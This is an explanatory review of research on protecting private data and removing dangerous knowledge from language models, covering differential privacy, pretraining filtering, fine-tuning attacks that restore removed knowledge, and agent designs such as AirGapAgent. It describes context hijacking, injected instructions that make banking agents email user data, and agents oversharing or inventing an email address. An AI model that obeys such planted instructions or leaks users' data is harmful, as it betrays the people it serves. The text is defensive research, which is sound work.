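In 2025, Google released *VaultGemma*, a model with 1 billion weights trained from the start with differential privacy (ε of 2 and δ of about 10⁻¹⁰). Google prompted it with the beginnings of about a million passages from its training data and detected no memorisation. Google did detect memorisation in the earlier Gemma 2 models, which were trained on the same filtered data.

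### The cost in accuracy

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2 XL from 2019. The first three rows are standard benchmarks from Google's report. The last two are from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, for which Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had each model write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that were correct.

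| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims about AI topics | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims about science topics | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Google describes VaultGemma as about as useful as an ordinary model from five years earlier. Some of the gap may be due to Gemma 3's newer design. But the science result is striking because VaultGemma had probably trained on the articles, while GPT-2 XL could not have, since they dated from after 2020.

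Limiting each record's influence makes it harder for a model to learn anything that appears in only a few records, whether a phone number or an obscure scientific fact. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by teaching GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without added noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in total.

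The models also made things up instead of leaving out what they had not learned. The added noise spreads probability over more possible words, including wrong ones. Before any fine-tuning, 32.9% of GPT-J's claims were correct. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned it on new articles about AI, this rose to 37.7% without differential privacy but only to 33.8% with ε at 16, so even a weak formal guarantee cancelled much of the benefit of the new data. With ε at 8, accuracy was 31.6%, slightly lower than before fine-tuning.

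### What counts as one record

The guarantee also depends on what the developer counts as a record, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. One person's details may appear in many sequences, and the guarantee applies to each separately, even when they are identical. Google's method could include the same document up to seven times. For a passage that appears in seven sequences, the guaranteed limit weakens from an ε of 2 to 14, or from a factor of 7.4 to about 1.2 million. The actual risk may be much lower, but the guarantee no longer rules out a serious leak.

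Knolle and colleagues saw this problem in practice. With ε at 1 for each medical record, the attack was more successful against some patients with several records than the limit for a single record would allow. A hospital can fix this by treating all of a patient's records as one, because it knows whose they are. Web text has no equivalent of a patient number, so a developer would first have to work out which pages are about the same person. Someone whose address appears on thousands of pages would get almost no protection from a limit that applies to each page separately.

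## Removing a field of knowledge from pretraining

Removing personal data from training text protects particular people. Developers can also leave out a whole subject, usually to prevent misuse. They might want, for example, a model that can teach biology but lacks any knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Such a model is a direct test of premise 1, that a system cannot disclose or act on what it does not have.

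Removing a field of knowledge from pretraining matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who download a model can switch off any external filter and train away its refusals. Models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards, so leaving out a dangerous field at that stage is an obvious safeguard to try.

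### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch to find out how well this works. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used specialist biology that is related to biological threats but is fairly harmless in itself. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model read 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted topics and picked out technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of them.
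2. A much smaller model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read each flagged document and estimated how likely it was to be about an unwanted topic. The filter discarded documents that scored above a threshold.

Searching for words takes little computing, and about 92% of documents contained too few of the terms to need the second stage. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

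The "strong" filter skipped the second-stage classifier and discarded every document the keyword list flagged. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final part that used higher-quality text. The "weak" filter differed only in the final part, where it also used the classifier and removed 4.96%.

The keyword list removed far more than it needed to. In a test on labelled documents, it caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of what it flagged was relevant. That share was probably lower in the training data. The classifier, when set to discard only documents it scored as more likely than not to be relevant, removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the keyword list alone removed. Much of the rest was probably harmless biology and medicine, since the list included terms as ordinary as "bioinformatics".

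### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested them with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on the unwanted topics. A model can do well without knowing the subject, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they measured how probable the model found each answer separately, so that it could not compare the options. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

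| Filter in main part | Filter in final part | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when each answer was scored separately. They stayed above chance on the multiple-choice version, perhaps because some questions still gave the answer away. To check whether the filtered models were just less used to the format, the researchers trained one filtered model and the unfiltered one further on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two percentage points, so the gap remained.

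General ability barely changed. With the strong filter, scores on a broad exam of 57 subjects fell from 44.9% to 43.2%. The small gains in the last column probably mean little, because they come mostly from a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and scores on that test also jumped after the multiple-choice practice. Standard tests could miss damage in specialised areas close to the removed topics.

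Even without filtering, the models learned little of this knowledge. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is similar in size but was trained on much more text. Leading models are far more capable than either, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether the same filter would keep this knowledge out of them.

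### Training the knowledge back in

Someone with a model's weights can train it further on text about the missing subject. Researchers call this adversarial fine-tuning, and they call a model that resists it tamper-resistant. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of unwanted topics. The two methods did about equally well before any attack. Further training quickly undid circuit breaking, even when the text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. Training on those articles had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

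In the main attack, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 305 million tokens from papers about the unwanted topics. This took 10,000 steps, each a single adjustment of the weights. In earlier studies, attackers had consistently undone safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted for far longer and were the most resistant in all but one comparison.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large number. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect finding good text to be harder than running the steps. The datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

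The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about the unwanted topics, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. This method did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the claim of tamper resistance. Their argument starts from mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Let *D* be a random set of harmful documents and Θ the weights of the trained model. If training never uses *D*, then

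I(*D*; Θ) = 0,

so the weights reveal nothing about those particular documents. But this says nothing about how many steps an attacker needs to teach the model the subject. The harmless text may have taught it most of what it needs. The same model can also be written with different weights that give identical outputs but respond differently to further training. Rosati and colleagues construct a simple model that contains no information about the correct answers and still learns them in a single step.

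They then tested the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released. They rewrote the weights in an equivalent form, which needed no extra data or training, and fine-tuned each model for 293 steps. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three runs, on the questions used in the attack and on held-out questions.

| Model | Questions used in the attack | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
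| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model's weights removed its disadvantage on the first set of questions and more than half of it on the second. When the unfiltered model was rewritten to learn slowly, it did slightly worse on the second set than the ordinary filtered model, even though it had been trained on the unwanted topics. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. This goes further than their results support, because the attack was short, the scores varied considerably between runs, and a gap of six percentage points remained on the held-out questions. But an attacker can choose how to rewrite the weights, so O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps are not a guaranteed minimum. The dispute does not affect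 their finding that the filtered models lacked the knowledge when released.

### Supplying the knowledge in context

An attacker may not need to put the knowledge back into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on the unwanted topics. They tested the models with the question alone ("closed-book") and with the abstract, which contained the answer, included ("open-book").

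The filtered models did well on the open-book test because they could find the answers in the text, even though they had never been trained on the subject. An agent with a search tool can do the same whenever it opens a relevant page. Under premise 1, such an agent still has the knowledge that the filter kept out of its weights.

Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with how a model processes the topic, wherever the information comes from. Models with this defence did poorly even when given the abstract, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection against attacks used one at a time. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

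How much this weakness matters depends on how easy the missing information is to find. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find it, a person could use the same tool without the model. The weakness can even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could offer everyone the filtered model and give only trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a database on the missing subject.

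The open-book result means that filtering pretraining data does not protect private data in an assistant's context. A model trained without any medical text could still copy a user's diagnosis into a restaurant's booking form. It might even be more likely to disclose medical information, because it would not know that a prescription for an adrenaline injector suggests a severe allergy.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

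Discarding whole documents wastes harmless text and misses short relevant passages in documents about something else. Models can learn from such passages. GPT-2, released in 2019, picked up basic French from training on English documents, some of which happened to quote a little French.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. Their models, with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medicine instead and tried to preserve biology. Only about 23% of their training documents contained no medical tokens. A document filter flagged 18% of the documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical.

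The filter has to classify each token using the words on both sides of it, since "virus" could refer to an illness or a computer program. To create training examples, Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable subjects. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated one. This let them label a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of just the last word. Running this tool on all the training data would have taken too much computation, so they used the labels to train a small classifier.

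They tried two ways of filtering the tokens it found. Masking leaves the medical tokens in place but does not train the model to predict them. For a passage with tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, training minimises

−Σ *m*ₜ log *q*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *q* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, and *m*ₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the medical tokens when it predicts the words that follow, so it can learn something about them indirectly. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. The model then never sees the medical words that the classifier caught, but it has to learn from sentences with gaps in them.

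### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford measured how well each model predicted medical text, and calculated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict it equally well. The slowdown is

*C*(filtered) / *C*(unfiltered),

where each *C* is the computing used in training. For the largest model, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. In other words, after token removal, the model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing.

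The figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it appears to depend on extending a trend line beyond the models the researchers trained. By a rough calculation from the models' sizes, the largest used only about 900 times as much computing as the smallest. But other tests also showed a large effect. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, while their biology scores fell slightly and their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. On health questions that people commonly ask, the models trained with token filtering answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

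Models pretrained without a field of knowledge usually still answered questions about it. One answer was "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and another listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. Differentially private models also made up answers about facts they had not learned, so removing knowledge does not by itself train a model to answer "I don't know".

The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip through the filter. Filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training.

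The 7,000-fold slowdown does not measure how much effort an attacker would need to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford tested that separately by fine-tuning their models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They also tested representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains a finished model to produce meaningless internal activity when given text on an unwanted subject. At the largest model size, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing masking took three times as many, and undoing document filtering took one and a half times as many. The RMU model was initially much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it improved almost immediately once fine-tuning began, which suggests that RMU had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

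### Adding active suppression

Filtering leaves a model without medical training, but it does not make medicine harder to learn later. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to do that by using some of the discarded documents as negative examples:

1. A classifier ranks the training documents by how medical they are, and the developer removes the highest-ranked ones until 20% of all tokens are gone.
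2. The most medical of these, containing 5% of all tokens, become the negative examples.
3. The model trains normally on the remaining 80%.
4. Once every 50 steps, it takes one step on a batch of negative examples, which adjusts the weights to make the correct next token less likely.

In its simplest form, an ordinary training step changes the weights θ to θ − η∇ℓ, where ℓ is the model's error on a batch of text, ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. A suppression step uses the medical error ℓ_med and reverses the sign, giving θ + *c*η∇ℓ_med, where *c* sets the strength of the suppression. This method, called gradient ascent, tends to damage a finished model's general abilities, but here the ordinary steps in between repair them. The suppression steps add about 2% to the computation for training.

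Glarou and Jaggi used the same attack as Rathi and Radford, fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions. They applied RMU to a model already trained on document-filtered data.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering and RMU | DETER |
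|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, the attack took about 20 times as long with suppression as with document filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, while the loss of general ability stayed small. Suppression caused some further loss of ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, though at the largest size the loss was smaller than with token removal.

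The suppressed models were still easy to attack in absolute terms. The 0.10 million tokens that undid document filtering amount to about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. DETER raised the amount of text needed to about 20 novels, only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The results also come from one subject and fairly small models, each pretrained only once.

A model's weakness at medicine before the attack did not reliably predict its resistance. In one variant, ordinary and suppression steps shared the running averages that training software keeps of past adjustments. The resulting model seemed almost unable to predict medical text, but nearly all of the weakness added by sharing the averages disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Keeping the averages separate made the suppression look milder, but the suppression lasted at least as long and did much less harm to the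 model's ability in biology.

### Why the recovery figures differ

O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance to about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, while in Glarou and Jaggi's test a filtered model recovered after 0.1 million. The two figures measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a filtered model needed to match the unfiltered one at predicting the next word of a medical paper. A model can improve at this quickly by learning the usual phrases of such papers and the order of their sections. O'Brien and colleagues fixed the length of the attack in advance and tested whether the model could answer questions, which requires particular facts.

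Glarou and Jaggi's results show how much the two measures can differ. They also recorded how unlikely the correct answers to medical questions were under each model, both before the attack and when the model caught up on medical papers. The table gives the results for models with 521 million weights, as the increase in error over the unfiltered model. An increase of 1 means that each token of the correct answer is typically about 2.7 times less likely.

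| Method | Tokens needed to catch up on papers | Extra error on questions before | Extra error on questions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12 million | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token removal | 0.18 million | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering and RMU | 0.16 million | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| DETER | 1.58 million | 5.33 | 2.32 |

After 0.12 million tokens, the filtered model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered one but was no better at medical questions than before, so it had learned the style of medical writing but not the facts. The same attack removed most of RMU's effect, leaving about as much ignorance as filtering had produced. DETER also lost more than half of its effect on questions and ended up about level with token removal, but this took almost nine times as many tokens.

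Other differences between the experiments affect the figures. O'Brien and colleagues' models were larger and were trained on more text relative to their size, and the topics they removed were much narrower than medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the settings that let the attacker recover the removed knowledge fastest. A developer therefore cannot use either figure to predict how long a different model would resist a determined attacker.

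### Working out what was removed

Even a perfect filter removes only text that states or discusses the unwanted facts, so a model might still work them out from hints in the rest of its training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The city can be identified only by combining several distances. The model could say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning or having any of the distances in its context.

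This is the problem of proxies again, with the clues spread over many documents. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a related experiment, in which researchers trained a model on statements about fictional chatbots, including that a chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German. The model had learned the behaviour from a description alone, so a filter that removes demonstrations of a skill could miss text that merely describes it. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models have also inferred the behaviour that researchers were training them to display, and could describe it when asked.

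The Paris experiment is weaker evidence against filtering than it may seem, because the model had already learned about Paris and its location in pretraining and only had to connect a label to it. Working out a missing laboratory technique from general biology would be much harder, because the answer would not already be in the weights. The filtered models' near-chance scores suggest that they did not manage anything similar, but these models were small and trained on relatively little text. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that passed a filter. The risk probably grows as models get better at reasoning, and a capable model could also infer missing facts from what it has learned while answering a question.

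### Which subjects a filter can remove

Filtering seems to work best on broad subjects. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that removing whole fields of science or engineering can give lasting protection, but removing niche scientific topics or tendencies such as toxicity does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. One likely reason is that a broad field has its own vocabulary and relies on many facts that rarely appear elsewhere, whereas a model can often work out a niche topic from related subjects.

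Broad removal also discards more useful knowledge. Attacking and defending computer systems require much the same knowledge, so a model that knew nothing about attacks would be of little use to people who have to stop them. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could release a filtered model to the public and a complete one to approved users. Because late filtering is much less effective than early filtering, the developer could create the complete version by adding the missing material near the end of training, without starting again.

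Commercial developers' data filtering is hard to judge. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers mention filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the results. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's own tests found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the model's pretraining text, but leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future work.

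### Whether a model must know a danger to refuse it

Some researchers argue that ignorance can make models less safe, because a model must recognise a harmful request to refuse it. Most of the evidence comes from studies of toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues cite two from 2025, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that removed toxic and other harmful text from the pretraining data. Even after safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones.

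O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on two of Maini and colleagues' models, each with 1.7 billion weights. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, but substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers to imitate.

Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, at least with token removal. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both types. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse noticeably more of the ordinary ones. The model trained with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

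They suggest that a model can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. After token removal, medical terms stand out because the model has hardly ever seen them. This would not work for toxicity, because an insult usually consists of common words that are offensive only in combination. A model needs examples to learn which combinations are harmful.

However, a model that refuses unfamiliar questions may not distinguish well between unfamiliar subjects. In Rathi and Radford's tests, small filtered models were much worse than an unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removed both subjects would therefore struggle to train the model to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other. The refusal test also used only straightforward, undisguised questions. O'Brien and colleagues did not give their biology models the later training that turns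 a model into a chatbot, so their experiments did not test whether those models would learn to refuse.

O'Brien and colleagues explain the conflicting results by distinguishing knowledge from propensities (tendencies to behave in a certain way). Precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, so a filter can remove most of their sources. A propensity such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on special facts and can emerge from almost any text. This explanation fits the results on biology, medicine and toxicity, although the toxicity experiments used small models.

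It also suggests that filtering pretraining data will do little to prevent prompt injection. An assistant can obey an instruction on a web page without specialist knowledge, using the same ability to follow instructions that it needs to do what its user asks.

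## Limiting the private data an agent can see and send

Even if an agent obeys an injected instruction, its developer can limit the damage by controlling in advance which private data the agent can see and where it can send that data.

### Context hijacking

A simple assistant holds all the user's data and decides, question by question, what to tell an outsider. Bagdasarian and colleagues showed that an outsider can exploit this through context hijacking, their term for describing a false situation in which sharing the data would be appropriate. For example, a restaurant that doesn't need a customer's age to book a table could invent an emergency in which lives depend on knowing it. Even modest claims about special circumstances, or about how the recipient would use the data, misled the agents the researchers tested.

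The researchers compare the attack to phishing and argue that it is harder to stop than a jailbreak. A developer can train a model never to give instructions for making a bomb, but can't train an agent never to share a diagnosis, because the user's doctor needs it. The attacker only has to convince the agent that sharing is allowed in the current conversation.

### How AirGapAgent works

AirGapAgent divides the assistant into two language models and lets only one of them talk to outsiders:

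1. The user states the task, such as booking a table at a particular restaurant.
2. The first model, the minimiser, reads the task, the user's data and a short rule about sharing. It considers each field in turn and selects those that suit the task.
3. The second model receives the selected fields and no others.
4. The second model talks to the restaurant and answers its questions from those fields.
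5. If the restaurant asks for anything else, the user decides whether to release it.

Let *t* be the task, *U* the user's data and *q* the restaurant's question. A simple agent's answer is A(*q*, *t*, *U*), so the question and the private data meet in the same model. With a minimiser M, the answer is

A(*q*, *t*, M(*t*, *U*)).

The question *q* is not an input to M, so nothing the restaurant writes can change which fields M selects. The restaurant can still fool the second model with a false story, but it can extract only the selected fields.

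### The 2024 results

Bagdasarian and colleagues created eight tasks and 20 fictional users, each with 26 data fields. The attacker knew the task, the agent's design and the names of the fields, and could ask one question. The main comparison used the 20 fields and six tasks for which the right decision was clearest. In the table, protection is the share of inappropriate questions that failed to obtain the data.

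| Model | Simple agent, plain question | Simple agent, hijacking | AirGapAgent, hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 90.9% |

One hostile question cut the simple Gemini Ultra agent's protection of private data from 94% to 45%, while AirGapAgent's protection remained at 97%. However, AirGapAgent correctly answered only 88.7% of appropriate questions, compared with 98.9% for the simple agent, because its minimiser sometimes withheld a field the task needed. Gemini Ultra also generated the labels for what was appropriate, which probably inflates its score.

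These models are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed against a current assistant. They do show how much an agent's design could change the outcome with the same model. The gap was just as wide on the full set of fields and tasks, where hijacking reduced protection to 33.1% for the simple agent and 93.2% for AirGapAgent.

### What the guarantee rests on

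AirGapAgent's guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot reach the minimiser. In the experiment, the user's data was a list with no text from outsiders. A real user's data includes emails and calendar invitations from strangers, and the minimiser could read hostile text in them before the conversation with the restaurant begins. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) also notes that the profiles never changed and that the design sets no formal limit on what leaks over many rounds.

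The guarantee also depends on the minimiser choosing the right fields. When a task did not call for a user's social security number, medications or religious beliefs, the minimiser always left them out. It left out ordinary details much less often, omitting an unneeded name 63% of the time, age 50% and weekly exercise hours 40%. Once an unneeded field gets through, its only protection is the second model's judgement, which is what hijacking targets.

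The minimiser protects data better when its task is described precisely. When the researchers described only the general area, such as "recommendation", average protection against plain questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. For film recommendations it fell from 95.7% to 50.0%, perhaps because the same description could cover restaurants and holidays. For table bookings it fell only from 99.8% to 96.6%.

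Even when a task is precise, people can disagree about which data are suitable for it. Holiday preferences were labelled as suitable for a job interview because an employer might need them to plan shifts, but many applicants would disagree.

Developers have since applied minimisers to material less structured than a list of fields. *Minim*, the local filter for web pages, cut the exposure of sensitive content irrelevant to the task by 89.9% in 662 test cases. It kept about 12% of page elements, either in full or in vaguer form. A minimiser can also check an agent's tool calls. Kochar and colleagues describe firewalls that reduce incoming messages to a structure fixed by the task.

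### Records the agent can still open

Giving an agent a short summary does not limit the private data it can see if it can also open the full records. Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GapLeak* with job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. In each case, the user supplied a summary that lacked one detail the website required. An agent returning a purchase could search the user's account for the missing order number and read payment details and other private records in the process.

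The website's operator controlled only the form, which included optional fields and text suggesting that extra information would help. The website contained no injected instructions. Across six models and three agent frameworks, agents that completed the task averaged 36.2% on a scale that combines how many kinds of the user's own data they sent with how sensitive those kinds were. They also disclosed 38.6% of the available details about other people, such as travel companions.

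The table shows how often agents completed the task on this website, and how often they did so without sending anything unnecessary.

| What the agent received | Completed | Completed with no unnecessary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Complete summary | 59.1% | 31.1% |
| Summary with one detail missing | 41.1% | 10.3% |
| The same, with advice to avoid sensitive records | 38.3% | 20.8% |
| The same, with explicit limits on records and fields | 29.8% | 23.3% |

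Instructions to the agent made disclosure rarer but caused more tasks to fail. The size of the increase in failures is unclear, because Cheong and colleagues elsewhere give 52.8% as the completion rate without instructions. In the medical task, the explicit limits stopped all unnecessary disclosure, but agents still opened the sensitive records.

Agents did not always search for a missing detail. In the job application, three models made up an email address instead, which disclosed nothing but ruined the application. With a complete summary and a neutral website, agents completed 83.3% of tasks and sent nothing unnecessary, so the tasks themselves did not require oversharing.

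Cheong and colleagues conclude that data minimisation is necessary but not sufficient. However, they did not test AirGapAgent, whose second model cannot open the rest of the user's data. Their result better supports a broad reading of premise 1, in which an agent "has" every record it can open. *PrivacySkills* (2026) uses the same reading in its tests, which check whether agents avoid reading unneeded personal data as well as whether they leak it.

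### Checking the form before it goes out

Cheong and colleagues' own remedy is to have a separate model check the completed form just before submission and clear any optional field whose content is not in the user's summary. In tests with three models, this cut the score for the user's own data from 32.4% to 1.2%, and for other people's from 43.9% to 1.4%. Task completion stayed at 65%.

The check never changes required fields, so it could not reduce completion. For the same reason, it did not remove the sensitive details that GPT-5.4 sometimes wrote into a required field. A hostile website could exploit this by marking every field as required, which the experiment did not test. This gives the adversary some influence over the minimiser, which AirGapAgent was designed to prevent.

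Asking the user to approve the completed form comes too late to keep the agent from reading the private records, and the form the user sees already looks ready to send.

### Oversharing without an attacker

Agents also send unneeded data when nobody is trying to obtain it. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, gave 15 agents everyday requests involving messages, calendars, to-do lists and other applications. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a colleague a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list. The agent sent all 12 items, including errands involving a plumber, a vet and a dry-cleaner.

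On average, the agents leaked something inappropriate in 67.9% of the 117 scenarios. The researchers had searched for scenarios that made other models leak, so the figure can be used to compare agents but not to estimate how often they leak in ordinary use. Among agents that completed more than three-quarters of the tasks, the leak rate on attempted tasks ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also completed the most tasks. An agent's success at tasks is therefore a poor guide to how often it leaks.

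Instructing three of the models to name the recipient and consider what was appropriate for that person before writing reduced their average leak rate on attempted tasks from 51.7% to 16.2%. Their task completion rate rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. A separate model that removed sensitive content from finished messages also reduced leaks, but completion fell from 63.3% to 22.5% because the model lacked information about the task and deleted things the recipient needed.

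Instructions of this kind address careless sharing by the agent, but they are a weak defence against an attacker. Bagdasarian and colleagues' simple agent was also instructed to protect the user's data, and a false story still led it to disclose that data.

### When the task needs the data

A minimiser cannot withhold data that the task requires. If a user asks a banking agent for an account balance, the agent must see the balance, so premise 1 does not protect it.

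Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, studied this situation with a fictional bank. They used AgentDojo, a standard test environment for agent security, whose banking section has 11 tools and 16 tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. They planted an instruction in the data the agent would read, telling it to email some of the user's details to an outsider. Four versions of the instruction asked for different combinations of data, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if any of the requested data leaked.

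Across six models, most attack success rates averaged around 20%, but they depended heavily on what data the attacker requested. When the attacker's instruction asked only for the password, five of the six models never complied. When it asked for other personal data without mentioning a password, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 93% of the time and Llama 4 did so 55% of the time.

The models revealed passwords more often when the attacker also asked for other details. With one other detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the password in 18.75% of cases and Llama 4 in 12.5%. With two, four of the six models revealed it at least occasionally. The researchers attribute the models' general reluctance to reveal passwords to safety training, which seems to have taught them to withhold data that looks secret, though data that doesn't, such as an address or a balance, can also be private.

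They then wrote 32 more tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48, divided into nine groups. Attacks succeeded about 15% of the time in most groups. Rates were highest for tasks that retrieved account information or managed profiles and login settings, and lower for payments and transfers. Retrieving data for the user closely resembles retrieving it for an attacker, so the injected request may seem like part of the user's task.

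The table shows how four defences affected GPT-4o. "Completed" means the share of tasks the agent finished with no attack under way.

| Defence | 16 tasks: completed | 16 tasks: attack success | 48 tasks: completed | 48 tasks: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 7.8% | 81.2% | 11.4% |
| Allow only the tools the task needs | 50.0% | 3.1% | 83.3% | 1.0% |
| Stop if a classifier detects an injection | 43.8% | 0% | 47.9% | 1.5% |
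| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 25.0% | 0% | 79.1% | 7.3% |
| Mark tool results as data | 78.8% | 7.0% | 73.1% | 10.3% |

The two perfect scores disappeared when the researchers added more tasks. With only 16 tasks, each one changes the completion rate by about six percentage points, so the left half of the table is a rough guide at best. The researchers also used fixed attack texts that were not designed to get around a particular defence.

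Restricting the agent's tools worked best on the larger set. The balance stayed in the agent's context, but the agent usually had no tool for emailing it to anyone. A developer can also keep the password out of the context by having ordinary software log in for the agent.

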